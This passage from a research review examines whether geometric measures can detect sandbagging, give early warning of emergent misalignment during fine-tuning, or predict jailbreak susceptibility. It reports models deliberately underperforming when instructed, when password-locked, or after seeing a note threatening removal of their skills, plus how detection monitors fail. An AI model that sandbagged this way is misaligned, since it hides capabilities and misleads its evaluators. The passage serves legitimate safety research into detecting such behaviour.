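Tice and colleagues produced sandbagging in three ways. They told some models to answer badly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Finally, they asked Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems, but showed it a note saying that developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%. The table gives some of the results.

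| Cause of sandbagging | Model and test | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Instructions | Mistral-7B, mathematics | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Instructions | Phi-3-medium, science questions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Password | DeepSeek-7B, mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Note about consequences | Mistral Large, mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

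The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every pair tested. With a single seed, the sandbagging version's ratio exceeded the normal model's highest ratio 82% of the time, from 61% for Llama-3-8B to 100% for the password-locked Mistral-7B. With five seeds, a simple classifier distinguished sandbagging from normal behaviour with 96% accuracy in models it had not been trained on.

Some of the large ratios are less impressive than they look. Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10% on the science questions before noise was added, since no score can exceed 100%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so noise could more than double the score just by making the answers random. A score so far below chance is also suspicious in itself.

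The result for Mistral Large is stronger, because a model can't solve open-ended mathematics problems by guessing. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 100% with two of the noise settings, and in those runs it no longer mentioned the note in its written reasoning. But the test had only 30 problems, and the sandbagging was fragile enough to disappear when the researchers removed a phrase about monitoring from the prompt.

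#### Later tests

The method worked much less well on models that other researchers had trained to evade detection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, had one team build sandbagging models and another try to find them. After this game, they tested noise on two password-locked models based on Llama-3.3-70B. One of these had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model.

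The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the spreads were 0.116 and 0.076. If those are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than an ordinary one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Taylor and colleagues simply told models to sandbag, the typical ratio was about 2.

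Adding noise also raised the scores of models that had received the password and were no longer sandbagging. A rise can therefore mean either that a model is hiding an ability or that the original prompt did not get its best performance. Taylor and colleagues judged the method unreliable, and too compute-intensive for long tasks because it needs so many runs.

Training on a single correct example restored full performance on every sandbagged task. Because it sometimes improved honest models too, it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

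A more targeted disturbance may work better than noise. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to sandbag. They recorded which attention heads tended to vary together when a model answered honestly and when it sandbagged. They then switched off the heads whose links to their usual group had weakened most.

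This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, in all four models and with four ways of grouping the heads. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. However, Niyigaba and colleagues needed recordings of the same model answering honestly to choose the heads, and an evaluator who suspects sandbagging may be unable to get such recordings.

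## Can measurements during training give notice of emergent misalignment?

Stopping a fine-tuning run early can often prevent emergent misalignment, but the developer has to know when to stop. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* shows how much the right moment varies. The researchers trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 updates and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Five of the models became misaligned in at least one run. For each of those runs, the table gives the last checkpoint at which the two models did not differ significantly in alignment, and the share of the coding skill the model trained on insecure code had learned by then.

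| Model | Run | Last safe update | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base version | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, base version | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

The last safe update ranges from 8 to 36. For Qwen3-235B, changing only the random seed moved it from 24 to 12. A developer therefore can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run, and a warning signal within each run would be valuable. Some updates labelled safe may not be, because the researchers scored 720 completions per model and could have missed a small early rise in misalignment.

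### A peak in the gradient and a turn in the weights

Two proposed signals take almost no extra computation. One is a peak in the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector, which training software usually records anyway. The other is a sudden rotation of the LoRA vectors. Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce both signals, which they attribute to a 2025 report by Turner and colleagues. They describe that report as finding a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes.

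To measure rotation, they took a LoRA vector v at step t and compared where it came from with where it went next:

rotation(t) = cosine between (v at t + 5) − (v at t) and (v at t − 5) − (v at t)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. The calculation needs the weights from five steps later, so even a perfect signal would arrive five steps late. This delay matters little in a run of 700 steps but a lot in a run of 40.

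The cosine can also rise when the weights have not changed direction. Suppose the vector drifts a distance d in a constant direction over five steps, while the random choice of training examples adds an independent displacement of length s. In a vector with thousands of entries, the cosine is then about −d²/(d² + s²). It is close to −1 when the drift is much larger than the noise, −0.5 when the two are equal, and −0.1 when the noise is three times as large as the drift. A run that is only slowing down can therefore appear to turn. Rao and colleagues excluded points where the vector had moved less than 0.0035, which removes the slowest stretches but not the noisy ones.

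They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, while others started and ended with the safe answers. One set-up trained a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, and the other trained rank-32 adapters throughout the model. During training, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight usual open-ended questions.

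The gradient norm rose clearly only near steps 700 and 1,400, where Rao and colleagues switched datasets, apart from a peak near step 200 that they consider spurious. A developer would already know about these switches. The norm was also lower on good data than on bad. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may resist misalignment, but a simpler possible reason is that the safe answers are easier for the model to predict.

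The LoRA vectors also turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not match any change in behaviour. In later phases, the rotation measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues compare rotations from the rank-1 runs with misalignment rates from the rank-32 runs, which weakens the comparison, though they report the same oscillating pattern in both set-ups. The replication covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it can't rule out a real transition in other models or datasets, but an alarm based on either signal would have been unreliable here.

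### A quick recovery that came from answer length

The same experiment at first seemed to show that misalignment is easy to reverse. About 40 good examples removed most of it, and a second round of bad data did not bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of bad data misaligned the model again.

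Longer answers change the gradients as well as the behaviour, so a geometric alarm calibrated on such runs could seem to track alignment when it is actually tracking length. Rao and colleagues also gave the models a standard jailbreak test and found no strong change, which is consistent with the earlier results on refusals.

### How far the weights have moved

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested simpler signals on a larger set of runs. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA and checked them every 10 steps. For each signal, they fitted a predictor of the misalignment rate on four datasets, then tested it on three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 test checkpoints.

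| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Size of the change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The total distance moved was a poor guide to which checkpoints were dangerous, but its distribution over the layers was much more informative. These figures somewhat overstate how well the signals work, because for each signal the table shows the type of predictor that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints in the test itself.

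None of the three signals measures curvature, and all of them estimate the model's current misalignment rather than its future misalignment. Advance notice is hard to get even with a much more accurate detector. A monitor based on the models' internal activations missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints. But of 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4.

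*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* mentions another weight-based signal, the cosine between the weight change and a known misalignment direction. It calls this signal promising but says the evidence comes only from models with 7 billion parameters.

### Gradients that trace the cause afterwards

Gradients can link insecure code to the misbehaviour that training on it produces. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected clearly misaligned answers from a Qwen and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They computed the gradient for each of those answers and for each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. If an insecure example and a misaligned answer have similar gradients, training on one pushes the weights in much the same direction as training on the other.

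In the Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example was more similar to the misaligned answers than a randomly chosen secure example 86.5% of the time. In the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance. The result helps explain how narrow data can have broad effects, but it can't serve as a warning, because the method needs misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model and takes the gradients at that model's weights.

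Reddy and colleagues also used the method before training, with a fixed collection of unsafe answers instead of a misaligned model's own answers. They scored 939,343 ordinary training examples and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded 37% of the time against a Qwen model trained on the remaining examples, compared with 47.7% after training on all of them. The method therefore gives some warning about the data, but the test measured jailbreaks, not emergent misalignment.

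Reddy and colleagues' method also doesn't use curvature. The method they adapted multiplies the gradients by an approximate inverse Hessian, but they dropped this step because they only needed to rank the examples.

### Misalignment follows the training loss

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model could learn the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned. Across several datasets and models, misalignment usually grew as the logarithm of the training loss fell, with each halving of the loss adding about the same amount of misalignment.

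A logarithmic relation would also help explain why misalignment can appear late, after the model has learned most of the task. Suppose alignment falls by 10 points each time the loss halves. When the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.8, the typical probability of each correct token rises from 0.20 to 0.45, a large gain in skill. When the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability rises only from 0.82 to 0.90, but alignment still falls by 10 points.

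To look for safer solutions, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules for varying the learning rate during training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better score. The table shows the largest score advantage among these pairs, on a scale of 0 to 100, for different numbers of test questions.

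| Questions and score | 24 questions | 50 | 100 | 200 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, alignment | 9.9 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 | – |
| Ordinary questions, harmlessness | 18.8 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 | – |
| Harmfulness test, alignment | 14.4 | 9.1 | 4.1 | – | 1.5 |
| Harmfulness test, harmlessness | 15.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 | – | 2.1 |

The safety benefit that some schedules appeared to have was probably mostly noise. With only 24 questions, they seemed to give much safer models, but with 320 the largest advantage was smaller by a factor of 7 to 10. That increase in questions should reduce random error by a factor of about 3.7.

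However, loss accounted for only about 71% of the variation in alignment between runs on the 320 harmfulness questions (a correlation of 0.84), and about 26% on 200 ordinary questions (a correlation of 0.51). Loss is also much less useful when the data change, since a model can reach a low loss on harmless mathematics without becoming misaligned. This may be why the loss-based predictor of Nghiem and colleagues, which had to work on new datasets, missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints.

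#### Safe and unsafe solutions with the same loss

Curvature can tell safe solutions from unsafe ones better than loss does only if some solutions of each kind have similar loss. Zhang and colleagues found no clear example of this among their 29 schedules, so there was little for curvature to separate. They left measuring sharpness to future work, and they can't say whether the runs ended in the same minimum or in different, equally misaligned ones.

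Changing the schedule is a rather weak way to look for alternatives, because every run shared the same starting point, data and objective. Safer solutions do seem to exist. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues that compared a broadly misaligned solution with a narrow one, in which the model misbehaves only on the training topic. The broad solution was more stable and had a lower loss.

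If "more stable" means that the loss rises less when the weights move, the more dangerous solution would be the flatter one. Using flatness as a simple sign of safety would then be misleading, and a developer who preferred flat minima would choose the more dangerous solution.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory has a different measure of the landscape that might explain why training tends to produce the broad solution. The theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its main measure is the learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted to the neighbourhood of a single trained model.

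The idea is to count nearby weights that are almost as good as the trained ones. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near the minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the standard gets stricter, so the data leave the weights a lot of freedom.

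For a model with a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε whenever w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has volume 2ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. The table also includes a steeper parabola and a weight that has no effect on the loss, and it counts only weights between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Second derivative at the minimum | Volume with loss below 0.01 | Volume with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
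|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | ½ |
| 100w² | 200 | 0.02 | 0.002 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.63 | 0.2 | ¼ |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The Hessian at the minimum is zero both for a loss of w⁴ and for a loss that doesn't depend on w, but λ differs between the two. λ is the same for w² and 100w², although the second loss is a hundred times as steep. This is because λ measures roughly how many directions the data constrain, not how tightly the data constrain them.

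#### Changing coordinates

λ avoids the rescaling problem because it ignores steepness. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Near the minimum, such a change can stretch or shrink volumes only by a factor between two fixed positive numbers, which alters the constant c but not the exponent. In the earlier model with weights w₁ and w₂, for example, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though the sharpness at those points is very different.

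This helps when comparing functions but not when predicting the effects of fine-tuning, because λ does not reflect how much faster gradient descent changes the function from the second point.

#### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large model, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by letting the weights wander near their trained values. Each sampling step follows the gradient of the loss slightly downhill, pulls the weights back towards where they started, and adds random noise. The estimate is

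λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss. If the pull is weak, the average excess loss for w² is 1/(2nβ), which gives exactly ½. The answer for 100w² is the same, because the sampler stays closer to the minimum on a steeper loss. For w⁴, the excess is 1/(4nβ), which gives ¼.

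Theorists have worked out the true coefficient for deep linear networks, and these estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. For other networks, the true coefficient is usually not known, so the estimates can't be checked, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing only models trained in similar ways.

The pull can also distort the estimate. If its strength is γ, a parabola with curvature μ contributes

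½ × a/(1 + a), where a = nβμ/γ

When a is 1, an ordinary parabola contributes ¼, the same as w⁴. Researchers choose γ largely by trial and error. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses 0.01, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses 200. If the loss didn't constrain them, individual weights would vary by about 10 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

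#### Why training might prefer a misaligned solution

*Patterning* (2026) explains that the coefficient determines which of several solutions with equal loss Bayesian learning prefers. Bayesian learning gives each set of weights a probability according to how well it fits the data. With n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad financial advice, and the broadly misaligned solution has a coefficient 10 lower than the narrow one. Since log 6,000 is about 8.7, Bayesian learning would favour the broad solution unless the narrow one had a loss at least 0.0145 lower. A rule such as "give bad advice" might well constrain the weights less than "give bad advice, but only about money", which would fit the account of Soligo and colleagues. But this is a conjecture, and fine-tuning with gradient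 descent is not Bayesian learning.

A low coefficient doesn't show that a model behaves well either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight that blends a simple function with an arbitrary lookup table. The lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16 and the simple function 1/2, so the model is biased towards the lookup table. The coefficient reflects what is easy for a particular model to represent, which may not be what its developers want.

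### Its record in tracking training

The best evidence that the coefficient can track changes during training comes from very small models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into five stages, with boundaries at plateaus where the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling.

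Most of the stages matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and then formed the attention heads that let it detect and continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In a second model with about 50,000 parameters, trained on regression problems, Hessian statistics did not show the clear boundaries that the coefficient did.

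These stages coincided with the changes in behaviour, so the coefficient marks these changes as they happen. The plateaus would be hard to use as an early warning, because Hoogland and colleagues found them by smoothing the whole curve after training. During training, a plateau looks the same as a pause in a longer rise. The researchers also studied abilities that models gained over a full training run, while emergent misalignment can appear within 10 fine-tuning updates.

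#### Does it add anything to curvature?

Ji and colleagues tested the measure in a much larger model, Pythia-1B, at 154 checkpoints from its original training. They chose matching nested brackets, a task with a known solution, and identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the ones that carry it out. For every component, they measured the local geometry and how much switching the component off changed the model's predictions.

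They found that the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When the pull back toward the starting weights was strong enough to prevent this, the loss barely affected where the sampler went. They therefore sampled from a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

Within that region, the coefficient added almost nothing to the Fisher information. Each estimate was split into a part that follows from the Fisher matrix and a correction for the loss not being an exact parabola. In a typical case, the correction was 0.032% of the Fisher part. There was also no clear gap between constrained and free directions, so the estimate depended on the sampler's settings. Over part of the range, raising β tenfold roughly quadrupled the estimate.

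The estimate does summarise the Fisher matrix differently from the trace, by counting constrained directions instead of adding up their curvatures. Each summary missed something:

- When a component's Fisher trace changed between checkpoints, its importance to the predictions tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But replacing the component's own importance with the trend for the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. The trace showed when the model was changing, but little about which part.
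- The count was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.13 for the general trend. But for the 26 bracket-matching components it was only 0.09. As these became more important, they grew stronger in directions that the data already constrained, which a count does not register.

The second result could matter for safety. If fine-tuning strengthens a tendency the model already has, the number of constrained directions might hardly change while the behaviour gets much worse.

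The usual sampler may still provide useful information when it moves further from the trained model. Its estimates rose as the model learned to track how far back the last unmatched bracket was, with a correlation of 0.46, and none of the local measures did this. But these estimates don't describe the landscape close to the trained model. Ji and colleagues also studied only one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between a component's coefficient and its importance was 0.64 on the artificial brackets and only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

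### The missing test

Nobody appears to have tested the local learning coefficient on emergent misalignment. Springer and colleagues ran the closest geometric experiment, which included bad medical and financial advice, but they scored the models on harmful requests.

Researchers could first test the Bayesian explanation without trying to predict misalignment. They could train one model to be broadly misaligned and another to misbehave only on the training topic, bring both to the same loss, and compare their coefficients. If the broadly misaligned model did not have the lower coefficient, that would cast doubt on the explanation. They should also report the Fisher spectrum, since the coefficient may be another way of summarising it.

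Testing it as an alarm would require far more computation. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* uses 800 sampling steps for each estimate, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses 32,000. The insecure-code runs lasted about 40 updates, so one estimate would take 20 to 800 times as many steps as the whole run. A developer would need several estimates within those 40 updates to get any notice. They could instead ask each checkpoint a few hundred questions.

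## Can geometry show which models are easy to jailbreak?

A jailbreak changes the prompt, not the weights. Weight curvature can therefore show which models are easy to jailbreak only if models that are more sensitive to weight changes also tend to be more sensitive to prompt changes. There are theoretical reasons to expect some connection, but very little evidence for it in language models.

### Weights, inputs and activations

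A model's weights are the same for every prompt. The model turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding. Each layer then computes further vectors, called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. The loss has a separate curvature for changes to the weights, to the embeddings and to the activations.

The connection between weights and inputs is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Changing the matrix by Δ has the same effect as changing the input by δ when the two products match:

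(W + Δ)x = W(x + δ) when Δx = Wδ

If W and x are the numbers 2 and 1, raising x by 0.1 and raising W by 0.2 both raise the output from 2 to 2.2. In general, the smallest change to the matrix W that has the same effect on the output as adding δ to x has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. A model that keeps refusing under every change to W of length up to τ therefore also keeps refusing when δ is added to x, provided ‖Wδ‖ is at most τ‖x‖.

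However, the match holds for only one input. If x is 5, the same change to the input raises the output from 10 to 10.2, while the same change to the weight raises it to 11. A prompt contains many tokens that pass through the same matrix, so a single Δ would have to match a different δ for each token.

In a transformer, each activation vector feeds several matrices and also bypasses them, so reproducing a change in that vector usually means altering several matrices at once. Many jailbreaks also add tokens to the prompt, and no change to W corresponds to an extra token.

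### What a wide basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues use this identity to argue that fragile weights imply fragile inputs. If the input can be any list of numbers, the embedding matrix can produce any vector, so every harmful change to the matrix has an equivalent change to the input. But real prompts consist of tokens, and the equivalent input will usually lie between tokens, so the argument doesn't show that a working jailbreak exists.

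They also argue that a wider basin makes a model harder to jailbreak. They reuse their guarantee for fine-tuning, but replace the distance the weights move with the combined distance between the old and new token embeddings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the guaranteed safety score stays above 0.5, which counts as safe, only if that distance is below about 0.0038. Replacing ten tokens would reach this limit if each embedding moved by just 0.0012.

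Chen and colleagues find that only a small fraction of substitutions are harmless enough, such as swapping a word for the same word with a space in front. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that add many tokens or change how the text splits into tokens. The researchers rightly call this part of their analysis heuristic.

They nevertheless conclude that larger models are more resistant to jailbreaks, because Qwen2.5-32B's basin is nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's. They base this conclusion on the bound, not on attacks against the two models. They did try one jailbreak prompt on several noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which all refused in slightly different words. But the original model also refused that prompt, so the test is little help in judging prompts that might succeed.

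### Flat regions where the model is wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give a more careful account of the connection for classifiers. They show that, at a minimum, changing the input by a distance δ raises the loss by at most

δ²L²κ / 2r² + a term that grows as δ³

κ is a simplified form of relative flatness for the last layer's weights, and is lower for flatter models. L limits how far the features entering that layer can move for each unit of change in the input, and r is a lower limit on the length of the feature vector. Halving κ while doubling L doubles the first term, so a model with flatter weights can have a weaker guarantee.

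For a single input, κ is the squared size of the last layer's weights, times the squared length of the feature vector, times the sum of p(1 − p) over the possible answers, where p is the probability the model gives each answer. The last factor is close to zero whenever the model is confident, even if its answer is wrong. When Walter and colleagues attacked image classifiers, sharpness rose as the prediction was about to change, then fell almost to zero as the model became confident in the wrong answer.

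They also made classifiers flatter by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant. If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, multiplying these weights by 5 reduces κ by a factor of about 200. If the layer has no bias terms, this never changes which answer is most likely. A language model that always chose its most likely token would therefore respond to every jailbreak as before, although its lower κ would make it look far more robust.

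The earlier paper *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) applied the same measure to three chat models with 7 billion parameters. An automated search modified each of 100 harmful prompts to make the model more likely to comply. For Vicuna, the prompts moved into sharper regions and then slowly into flatter ones. Guanaco showed a weaker version of this pattern, while Llama-2's prompts stayed in comparatively sharp regions.

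Walter and colleagues suggest that sharpness could help detect jailbreak prompts. But they expect stronger attacks to reach flat regions, where a detector that looks for high sharpness would miss them. They measured how sharpness changed during an attack and did not test whether sharper models were easier to attack.

### A comparison across image classifiers

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) compared many image classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. For each classifier, they added random noise to the weights, ran the attack again on the noisy copy, and measured how much the loss on the attacked images rose.

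Models that were flatter by this measure had a lower loss under attack, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was only 0.54 when flatness was measured with the most damaging weight changes that could be found instead of random ones. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was not correlated with robustness. Rescaling one model changed that eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting the model's robustness.

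Even the best measure was sometimes clearly wrong. Of the 19 classifiers that Stutz and colleagues list in detail, the flattest misclassified 58.6% of attacked images, while a slightly sharper one misclassified only 48.9%. Calculating the measure also requires attacking the model repeatedly, which already shows how well the attacks work. The flatness of the ordinary loss can be measured without attacks, but the researchers do not expect it to correlate with robustness.

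### ShaPO

The most direct evidence from language models comes from a training method called ShaPO. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, who are not the team behind AsFT, designed it to flatten only the part of the loss landscape that matters most for safety:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the model's final-layer activations.
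2. Select the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose output vectors best match the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train the whole model with SAM, but move only those neurons' weights in the uphill step.

In a preliminary test, fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss. Yang and colleagues then trained four models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of safer and less safe answers. They tested all four on harmful requests from the same dataset, and the two largest also on four other benchmarks.

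On the four other benchmarks, the average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 22.9% after DPO, a standard method for training on pairs of answers, and 0.7% after the best version of ShaPO. That version also uses a separate model to score the answers and builds on Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for unreliable labels, so the difference can't be attributed to flattening alone. The table shows the effect of flattening alone, as measured by one of the two judge models.

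| Training method for Llama-3-8B | Attack success without flattening | With flattening |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.8% | 26.3% |
| DPO with answer scores | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Dr.DPO with answer scores | 2.3% | 1.3% |

Flattening helped each time, but much less than the other changes did. Switching from DPO to Dr.DPO, with no flattening or answer scores, reduced the rate from 28.8% to 3.7%, about ten times the reduction from flattening alone. With DPO, flattening all the neurons reduced the rate to 26.8%, and flattening only the safety-related ones reduced it by just half a point more. Flattening randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

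These benchmarks mainly test whether safety training carries over to unfamiliar requests. Prompts tailored to get round a particular model's refusals are a harder test, and flattening might help either more or less against them.

#### Does measured sharpness rank the models?

Yang and colleagues also report the largest Hessian eigenvalue for four versions of Llama-3-8B. The attack success rates below are averages over the four other benchmarks and both judges.

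| Version | Largest eigenvalue | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 25.2 | 46.3% |
| DPO | 15.0 | 22.9% |
| Dr.DPO | 9.5 | 2.1% |
| ShaPO without answer scores | 6.2 | 1.4% |

The flatter versions were safer every time. However, this compares four versions of one model, and better safety training could both lower the curvature and improve the answers. The size of the drop in curvature was also a poor guide to the size of the improvement. From DPO to Dr.DPO, the eigenvalue fell by about a third and the attack success rate fell by 21 points. From Dr.DPO to ShaPO, the eigenvalue fell by another third, but the attack success rate fell by less than one point.

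As with SAM and generalisation, a benefit from flattening doesn't mean that sharpness can identify which of two models is easier to jailbreak to begin with. Before this training, the attack success rate was 46.3% for Llama-3-8B and 23.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. That gap is about nine times the effect of flattening with DPO, so other differences between the two models could easily outweigh a difference in sharpness.

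Yang and colleagues also derive a safety margin, the distance the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe, which grows as curvature falls. Reducing the largest eigenvalue from 25.2 to 6.2 would double this margin, other things being equal. But the margin doesn't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks, because they leave the weights unchanged.

### The steering Hessian

Jailbreaks change a model's activations rather than its weights, so curvature in activation space is more relevant to them. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations at one layer while it runs. The vector is usually the average difference between activations on examples of the desired behaviour and on examples of its opposite. Steering with this vector is unreliable and can move the model away from the desired behaviour.

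*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. For refusal, that loss is −log of the probability that the answer begins with "I", as in "I can't help with that". The matrix has only about 4,000 rows, and estimating its steepest and flattest directions takes about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU.

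Adding the same steering vector at every token position is equivalent to giving the layer an extra bias term. The steering Hessian is therefore the part of the weight Hessian for that bias, which covers a few thousand weights out of billions. A jailbreak, by contrast, shifts the activations differently for each prompt and token, and only in ways that some text can produce.

Azizi and colleagues tested four behaviours at three layers in each of three models, for a total of 36 conditions. The 15 sharpest directions contained only 1% to 5% of the standard vector's squared length. Steering with that part alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs across the conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed refusal on every input at all three tested layers.

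The lower figures are less striking than they seem, because random control vectors also reversed behaviour on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The sharp directions exceeded 86% in 17 of the 36 conditions.

Removing the sharp part strongly affected refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused, with ranges across layers. Standard steering was meant to increase this share.

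| Model | No steering | Standard steering | Sharp directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | Not listed | 36–62% |

The Mistral result is less certain because the scoring relied mainly on keywords. When a language model judged the same unsteered answers, the refusal rate was 52% instead of 12%.

This is good evidence that curvature can improve a steering vector. Azizi and colleagues also write that the sharp directions expose a model's safety vulnerabilities, but their reverse experiment suggests otherwise. When they steered Qwen away from refusal using only the sharp part, it fully complied with 2% of harmful requests, and many of its other answers were incoherent. Llama refused every request. Steering away from refusal worked best after they removed the sharp part. Qwen then failed to refuse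 80% of requests and Llama 40%, compared with 68% and 33% with the standard vector.

The sharp directions therefore seem to show where a push disrupts the model, not where its refusals are easiest to bypass. They also don't rank the three models by safety. Llama had the greatest average contrast between sharp and flat directions for refusal, but its refusal rate without steering was between those of the other two models.

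### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares weight curvature with jailbreak rates across many unmodified language models. Stutz and colleagues come closest, but they studied image classifiers, and their flatness measure already includes the attacks. For now, there is no good reason to think a sharp language model is easier to jailbreak than a flat one.

Yang and colleagues report attack success rates for nine versions of Llama-3-8B but curvature for only four, so measuring the curvature of the other five would be a good place to start. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of one of those five from 46.3% to 64.0%. If it also lowered that version's curvature, flatness would have been a misleading sign of safety. A fuller test would give every version the same set of tailored jailbreaks and check whether curvature still predicted the results among versions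 that were equally confident in their refusals.

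## Does training for flatness make safety last longer?

If high curvature makes trained behaviour fragile, flattening the landscape should make that behaviour last longer. Testing this by flattening the landscape is more informative than looking for a correlation, because the researchers change the geometry themselves. Guo and colleagues flattened it during fine-tuning, with ASAM, and ShaPO used flattening to defend against harmful requests. But a developer who releases a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune it, so the developer has to do any flattening before release.

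### How SAM changes an update

SAM climbs a distance ρ from the current weights θ, then updates θ with the gradient it finds there:

ε = ρ g(θ) / ‖g(θ)‖

new θ = θ − η g(θ + ε)

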